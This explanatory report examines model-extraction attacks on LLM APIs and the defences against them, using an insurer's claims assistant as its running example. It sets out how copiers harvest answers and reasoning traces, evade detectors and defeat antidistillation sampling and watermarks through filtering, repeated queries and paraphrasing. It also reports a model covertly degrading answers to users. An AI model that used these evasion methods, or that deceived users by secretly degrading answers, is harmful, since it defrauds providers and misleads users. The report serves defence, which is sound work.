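Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If the student is trained only on the answer "Covered" for the customer whose windscreen cracked in a hire car in Spain, it may learn that windscreens are always covered. A trace might show that the policy includes glass, that hire cars count for up to 30 days, and that Spain is on the list of countries. The student can then learn which conditions matter and apply them to a cracked mirror in Portugal.

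*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this. The researchers used 1,000 queries to copy a Llama model with 70 billion weights into one with 8 billion. A copy trained on full answers solved 84.8% of school maths problems, while one trained mainly on short answers cut from the larger model's text solved 77.5%. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, the copy trained mainly on short answers did better, 63.4% to 58.6%. The two methods also worded their prompts differently, so answer length may not explain the whole gap. But it makes sense that written steps help most with problems that take several steps.

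Anthropic, OpenAI and Google try to keep their models' reasoning traces private by returning them to customers only in encrypted form. Willison (2026) reported this in August in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, along with research showing that outsiders could still recover some of the traces.

#### What the student does not learn

The student doesn't get the teacher's weights or training data, and it may be too small to learn everything the teacher can do. It also misses whatever the prompts didn't cover. Dai and Dong trained students on correct but useless facts, such as obsolete medical theories, and the students' agreement with the original model on medical exams didn't measurably improve. Dai and Dong chose useless facts deliberately, but a careless copier could waste queries on similar ones.

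A copy of the claims assistant also has no access to the policy documents that the original looks up. It can only repeat the terms that applied when the competitor collected the answers, even after the insurer changes those terms.

### How much additional queries help

More answers should help, but each one adds less than the one before. Diao and colleagues analyse the gap between a student's performance on the answers it has seen and on new ones. Under standard assumptions, their upper limit on this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of independent answers, so four times as many answers halve the limit. The limit doesn't measure how good the student will be, because a small model may do equally badly on seen and new answers.

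Jagielski and colleagues' 2019 experiment with small pictures of animals and vehicles shows a similar pattern. The original model was right on 95.75% of the test pictures:

| Queries | Copy trained only on the answers | Copy that also used pictures without answers |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.4% | 88.0% |
| 1,000 | 73.5% | 90.6% |
| 4,000 | 86.5% | 93.3% |

In the middle column, the distance to the original roughly halves each time the number of queries quadruples. A copier with plenty of unlabelled pictures did better with 250 queries than one without them did with 4,000, so the number of queries alone is a poor measure of the danger. The insurer's competitor would have a similar advantage if it already had thousands of questions from its own customers.

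The newest results for language models don't show steady growth. Liu and colleagues trained students with four methods on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries and averaged their accuracy over six standard tests:

| How the student learned | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the teacher's answers | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| By learning to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
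| From templated prompts and shortened answers | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% |
| From answers to generated and follow-up questions | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% |

Using a hundred times as many queries raised accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and in the worst case lowered it by more than five points. One reason is probably that the student had little to gain. It was already a capable assistant from the same family as the teacher, and 80% of the questions were ordinary chat requests rather than exercises in the skills tested.

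The training also seems to have gone wrong at 10,000 queries. The share of repeated four-word sequences in the first student's answers rose from 12% to 46%, and its answers resembled the teacher's much less than before. A more careful copier would notice this and change the settings.

The benchmark therefore shows that collecting additional general answers can be a waste of money, but it provides little evidence about a copier who targets a skill that the student model lacks. Nie and colleagues' 96% for mathematics suggests that such a copier can gain a lot. Nobody has published a reliable curve showing how the quality of a copy changes with the number of queries for a current commercial model, so the insurer can't pick a number below which its assistant is safe.

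### What someone can do with a copy

The most direct harm is lost revenue. Tramèr and colleagues copied a credit-scoring model on BigML, a service that let owners charge for each prediction. It took about ten minutes and 1,150 queries. Anyone who expected to need more predictions than that could save money by copying the model first.

With a language model, the copier also has to pay for training and running the student. Copying now looks cheaper than training a model of one's own for anyone who starts from a good open-weight model, although Carlini and colleagues wrote in a 2024 blog post that most people, themselves included, had thought it generally would not be. Training Llama 3 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to Wang and colleagues, and a copier who starts from an existing model doesn't have to repeat that work. If the insurer charged one cent per answer, 100,000 answers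 would cost a competitor $1,000, far less than the cost of the years of staff work behind them.

A copy may also lack the original's safeguards. The provider's safety filters run on its own machines, so the copier doesn't get them. The student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the copier collected refusals and kept them in the training data, and many copiers would remove them as useless. A copy of the claims assistant would also lack the insurer's check on bank account numbers. Customers who received a wrong number might still blame the insurer if the copy used its name.

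Copying a model can also expose the people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues studied a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct the faces by querying the model directly, but reconstructing all 40 would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed the faces from the copy. The results looked the same as those from the original.

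Finally, an attacker can use a copy to practise in private. Someone who had copied the insurer's payment model could try thousands of invented claims on it and submit only the one most likely to pass without a check. The insurer's logs would show the questions used to make the copy and one ordinary-looking claim, but none of the practice attempts. With a copy of the claims assistant, the attacker could look for wording that makes it promise cover the policy doesn't include. A trick is more likely to work on the original if the copy has higher fidelity, but the copy needn't be very good. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and colleagues in which copies agreed with the original about 80% of the time, and inputs that fooled the copies usually fooled the original too.

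## Protecting an API against model extraction

Users of an API necessarily see its answers, but the insurer can make copying the claims assistant slower or more expensive, or make the copy less useful. How well any defence works depends on the copier's budget and what the API allows them to do.

### The attacker's budget

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes an attacker by a query budget, a data budget and an interface profile. The query budget is the number of requests the attacker can send, which depends on money, usage limits and how quickly the provider bans accounts. The data budget is the number of different prompts the attacker has, and good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk. The interface profile is everything the API accepts and returns. For example, an API may return a model's reasoning in full, as a summary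 or not at all.

Suppose a competitor has 2,000 real questions from its own customers and can send the claims assistant 10,000 requests. It can ask each question five times and keep the best answer. If the insurer limits it to 1,000 requests, it has to choose which half of its questions to ask. The insurer can't control what the competitor does with the answers on its own machines, so Libon and colleagues don't count filtering, rewriting or training toward the competitor's budget.

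Most published tests of defences assume an attacker who sends each query once and trains on the unaltered responses. A defence that passes such a test may fail against an attacker who repeats queries or cleans up the responses before training.

### Extraction campaigns in 2026

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from three campaigns. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

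The exchanges came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of 667 each. Spread over a month, that would be 22 a day, which is normal for an honest user. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have stopped the average account. Banning accounts one at a time didn't work well either, because the proxy services that sold access replaced each banned account with a new one. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with other customers' requests.

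OpenAI later found a campaign with even less activity per account. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt, starting in early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four per user. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of users had reached 15,000. The attackers did not break into a database or directly access stored conversations. OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it published no technical evidence for this.

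Google has had similar trouble, with more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini, as O'Grady (2026) reports.

The US government made the broadest accusation in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's report. The six companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies described copying as the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

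American models plausibly contributed to Chinese ones, but "core" is a stronger claim. Billions of tokens are few beside the trillions a company uses to train a base model, but they could matter a great deal in the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools, so the token count doesn't settle the question. The advisory also mistakenly lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025.

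### Returning less

Customers lose nothing when an API leaves out information they don't use. The insurer's payment model should return only "pay" or "check", because a few exact probabilities would reveal its weights. Even then, someone who can submit invented claims needs only about 28 queries to find where the model switches between the two answers. Any reasonable usage limit would allow that many, so the insurer should run the model only on claims that customers have actually filed.

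The claims assistant needs to return only its answer and the supporting policy clause, not token probabilities, search scores or written reasoning. Customers don't need to change the model's settings or write the opening words of its answer, an option called prefill. Some APIs offer prefill, but Anthropic has removed it from newer Claude models.

Large providers put most of their effort into hiding reasoning traces. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 reports an Anthropic test of how useful these traces are for training a copy. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software bugs, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Summaries therefore made the data less useful, but a copier could still train a good model on them.

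Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. O’Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for these tokens and need them to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. This objection is serious for an agent that can delete files, but matters less for a claims assistant that only answers questions.

Protecting the traces can also break customers' software. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule that applies to API accounts opened since 31 August 2026, and to every account on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A program that continues a conversation must return Claude's encrypted reasoning together with the unchanged earlier messages. Programs that shorten long conversations by rewriting them now get an error. Developers can continue without the earlier reasoning, but this can use many more tokens. If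 the insurer's gateway trims conversations to save money, the team should test it before moving to one of these models.

### Identity checks and limits

A usage limit restricts each account, and an identity check makes it harder to open more accounts. They work best together because the number of queries a copier can make is roughly the number of accounts multiplied by the limit on each.

Unlike the operator of a public chatbot, the insurer can require a policy number, so every extra account costs a competitor a premium. Suppose the limit is 20 questions a day and a policy costs $500. A competitor who wants 100,000 answers could buy 100 policies for $50,000 and finish in 50 days, or buy ten for $5,000 and take 500 days, by which time the policy terms may have changed. Few honest customers would notice the limit, because hardly any have 20 questions in a day.

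An attacker could get around this limit with stolen customer logins or through any part of the assistant that works without a login. If the insurer wants a public page for people shopping for a policy, it can run that page on prepared answers. The limit also doesn't prevent small thefts, since a competitor who needs only 1,000 answers could collect them from one account in 50 days.

Public providers find identity checks harder because they want new customers to start within minutes. Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which the copiers had exploited most. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce.

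### Detecting extraction in the traffic

A provider can rarely tell from a single request what someone plans to do with the answer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. The prompt is harmless on its own but becomes harmful when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic's detectors therefore check for a very high volume of requests on a few subjects, repeated structures and a focus on skills that are valuable for training.

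Copiers can avoid some of these signs. The October 2026 extraction benchmark by Liu and colleagues included three detectors that examine only the questions. Two detected an attack that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups. When the attack used ordinary questions from a fixed collection, the detectors could hardly distinguish it from honest use. A competitor that sent its own customers' real questions to the claims assistant would probably look like a customer.

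#### Why most flagged accounts are honest

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when copiers are rare, as with malicious files on a model hub. If *g* is the share of accounts that are extracting, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged accounts that are guilty is

*g* × *d* / (*g* × *d* + (1 − *g*) × *f*)

Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts are extracting its model. A detector with the same 99% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate as the model scanner would flag 10,098 accounts, of which 99 would be extracting the model. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take a person 1,683 hours.

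Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the detection rate, which can add only one more guilty account:

| False-alarm rate | Guilty accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The provider can also reduce false positives by first looking for linked accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Suppose 1,000 of the million accounts share a payment card with others or send nearly identical prompts, and all 100 copiers are among them. The original detector, applied only to this group, would flag 99 guilty accounts and nine honest ones. The share of flagged accounts that are guilty would rise from 1% to 92%, and checking all 108 would take 18 hours.

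This works only if the copiers leave such links. The need for these links is also why the three US agencies want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they see, since each may have only a few accounts from the same campaign.

When a detector flags an account, the insurer should respond with a step it can easily undo, such as asking the customer to log in again, lowering the daily limit or having someone look at the questions. Cutting off every flagged account would mostly affect honest people, some of them in the middle of a claim.

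### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence of a cut of around 90 to 99% in the data that copiers harvest. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the underlying measure, the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

Besides the rule on returned reasoning, Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to recognise and block attempts to extract reasoning traces. Accounts that keep trying get stricter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic also charges them for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

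The reduction of 90% to 99% is large, but between 1% and 10% of the data still gets out. If a campaign of 16 million exchanges shrank by the same proportions, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain. Even the lower number is about the size of DeepSeek's whole campaign against Claude. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would leave out any new method that its detectors miss.

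许 reports that the classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If that is the rate per request, a developer who sends 1,000 honest requests a day could have up to one blocked each day on average. Anthropic says it turned away meaningful revenue from copiers, who would have paid for trillions of tokens. A provider that did nothing would have kept that money, which is a reason to doubt that every provider will act.

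OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes defences that include training the model to resist extraction, filtering requests and answers, and investigating coordinated accounts. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that these figures are averages over the tests. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

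A copier who wanted 100,000 reasoning traces would have needed about 185,000 attempts at the old success rate and would need 50 million at the new rate of 0.2%. The copier would have to pay for 270 times as many requests, which would also give OpenAI more chances to notice. But the 0.2% rate applies only to the attacks OpenAI tried. Someone who finds a better attack will succeed more often, as happened in July.

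Neither company's result shows how good the copies are now. Both also concern hidden reasoning, but a provider has to give its customers the finished answers. Nie and colleagues' mathematics experiment showed that full written solutions can be enough to make a good copy. The claims assistant's answers are short and contain no long reasoning, so the insurer would gain little from most of what Anthropic and OpenAI have built.

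### Altering the answers

A provider can also change its answers so that they are useful to read but bad to learn from. The best-known method is *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The provider adds a second score to the model's normal score for each possible next token. The second score estimates how much learning from that token would harm a student:

adjusted score = normal score + λ × estimated harm to a student

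The provider can't see the student model that a copier trains on the API's answers, so it uses a small stand-in model to estimate how those answers would affect the student. The parameter λ controls how much the provider alters its answers to harm the student. If λ is zero, the answers are normal. Raising it harms the student more but also makes the answers worse.

A talk on the method, *Antidistillation Sampling*, gives an example from school mathematics. At a setting where the teacher model still solved 80% of the problems, the accuracy of student models trained on its answers fell from 62% to about 45%. Most of the text looked reasonable, but computer codes appeared in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The speaker expected copiers could get around the method by filtering the answers.

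Libon and colleagues confirmed this. They used the same models and 5,231 of the same type of problem, and varied only what the copier did:

1. They deleted repeated passages from the answers before training. This took no extra requests and recovered much of the lost accuracy. Without this step, the strongest settings had left students worse than before they were trained, and with it students improved at every setting tested.

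2. They allowed the copier to ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many requests as problems, students did almost as well as those trained on normal answers at the three weakest settings.

3. They let the copier choose the first word of each answer. This single word added about five percentage points, and with enough requests students recovered almost completely at every setting.

Providers can't easily forbid repeated requests, because honest customers need to make them too. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, a customer needs about 1.4 attempts per problem on average (1 / 0.7), or about 7,500 requests for 5,231 problems. Libon and colleagues argue for assuming that a copier can make at least this many requests. At the defence's stronger settings, that was enough to make it nearly useless. A provider that spoils its answers more also has to allow everyone more requests.

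They did not test the method behind an API that also shortens or summarises reasoning, where it might work better. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues also showed that altering answers gives uneven protection. Antidistillation sampling weakened the attack that generates its own questions but had little effect on a student that simply imitated the answers. A method that rewrites reasoning traces gave more consistent but still modest protection. The US agencies report that Chinese companies already check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

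#### Secretly worse answers

Providers can limit the harm to honest customers by altering only the answers they give to suspected copiers. The US agencies recommend this and suggest doing it subtly. But the detector in the earlier example would wrongly flag 9,999 honest accounts, whose owners would get worse answers without being told.

Anthropic tried hidden degradation in June 2026, when its new model, Claude Fable 5, gave deliberately less effective answers to some requests without notifying the user. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the target as suspected distillation, but Anthropic's own documentation, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, describes it as the development of leading language models, such as work on training systems. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic had to apologise. It then switched to visibly sending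 flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Visible safeguards are easier for attackers to probe, and WinBuzzer warns of more false alarms while the classifiers improve.

Anthropic was right to change this. An honest user who knows that a request went to a weaker model can rephrase it, complain or use another service, but one who doesn't know may rely on a bad answer. The insurer should never secretly degrade answers, because a customer wrongly told that a cracked windscreen isn't covered may pay for the repair themselves.

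### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's answers. It doesn't prevent copying, but the owner hopes that a student model trained on those answers will pick up the pattern. The owner can then query a suspected copy and check for it. The watermark changes the wording only slightly, so honest customers lose little.

In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly prefers one half. An unrelated model would choose tokens from that half 50% of the time. If a copy chose them 52% of the time, the owner would need about

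(4 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 10,000 tokens

to be confident, where 4 is the number of standard errors that keeps false alarms to about 1 in 30,000. If training weakened the preference to 50.5%, the owner would need 160,000 tokens.

In practice, the student often doesn't learn the pattern. Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks by training copies of a 72-billion-weight Qwen model. ADFP often left no detectable signal. GINSEW worked most clearly on the attack that generates its own questions. With Radioactivity, students sometimes scored lower on the detector after training on watermarked answers than after training on normal ones.

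The benchmark also tested two ways of removing a watermark. The copier either paraphrased the answers with another model or translated them into French and back before training. A student trained on normal answers had an accuracy of 58.3%:

| Answers used for training | ADFP | GINSEW | Radioactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 60.3% | 56.3% | 58.1% |
| Watermarked, then paraphrased | 56.7% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
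| Watermarked, then translated and back | 48.9% | 51.1% | 48.6% |

Both methods weakened the Radioactivity signal, translation more so. But translation also lowered the student's accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, and both methods made its answers much less like the original's. A copier who wants to remove a watermark therefore has to accept a worse copy. With ADFP, the copier had nothing to remove because no signal had reached the student.

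DuFFin, a tenth defence in the benchmark, measures how closely a suspect model's answers to a set of test questions match the original's, without altering the original's answers. It did not reliably rank copies above unrelated models. An insurer that accused a competitor based on such a test could easily be wrong, so it should treat a match as a reason to look for other evidence, such as the competitor's accounts in the insurer's own logs.

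A cheaper marker may serve the insurer better. The insurer could have its assistant use a few unusual but harmless phrases or fictional examples in some of its explanations. If a competitor's assistant repeats several of them, the insurer can easily explain that to a judge. However, a copier who spots the phrases can delete them, and the markers must not include false statements about cover.

### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

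The dispute is about training on a competitor's model without permission, and nobody in it objects to distillation itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes authorised distillation from the "adversarial" kind. Companies use authorised distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI sells customers tools for it.

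The American companies and their government treat model extraction as a security problem as well as a financial one. Anthropic argues that copied models approach the abilities of the originals but lack comparable safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, and that copying helps Chinese companies get around US limits on chip exports. The argument about safeguards has some force, but it applies equally to a company that trains a powerful model from scratch and releases it without safeguards. Copying only makes it quicker and cheaper to produce such a model.

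In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mainly Chinese entities of deliberate, industrial-scale copying, and China's embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as detection improves.

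Some critics in the US consider the outrage over distillation selective. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation a standard technique and using closed APIs for it a grey area. It notes that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. It also cites a trial in which OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that leading AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers over their own training data.

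These comparisons weaken the claim that copying is obviously theft, but they don't excuse the deception in the campaigns, which is easier to condemn than the training. NVIDIA used models that their makers had published for anyone to download, whereas the campaigns against Claude used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around rules that the account holders had accepted.

The legal position at the end of 2026 roughly follows that distinction. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regarded the copying as a breach of their terms of service, which is a breach of contract. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that bought the answers from a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms. Enforcing a judgment in another country is also difficult.

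It is less clear whether copying is also illegal without a contract, and *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, treats the question as open. US copyright law is a poor fit because it protects only works with a human author. US trade-secret law lets people examine a product to learn how it works, but it counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. A provider would therefore have a stronger case against someone who lied to open accounts than against an ordinary customer who trained on the model's answers.

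The US government has so far mostly warned and coordinated. ASIS International reports that after the April memo, the government planned to share information with AI companies and was exploring ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. The September advisory calls the campaigns malicious, but it is not a court judgment and doesn't make anything illegal. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that companies' own defences are necessary but insufficient, and that export controls can help because copying on this scale takes a lot of computing power.

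The insurer's own terms, which customers accept before they use the assistant, should forbid automated collection of its answers and training a competing model on them. They should also let the insurer suspend the accounts of customers who do either. The insurer should keep enough logs to prove a breach, within the retention limit it has set for customers' data.

The team also has to follow its provider's terms. If it saves the hosted model's answers to difficult questions and fine-tunes Answer-8B on them, it is distilling the provider's model. Some contracts allow this for a company's own use but forbid it for competing products. The team should get the provider's written permission before training, and require the contractor who builds the adapter to disclose any model whose answers they used.
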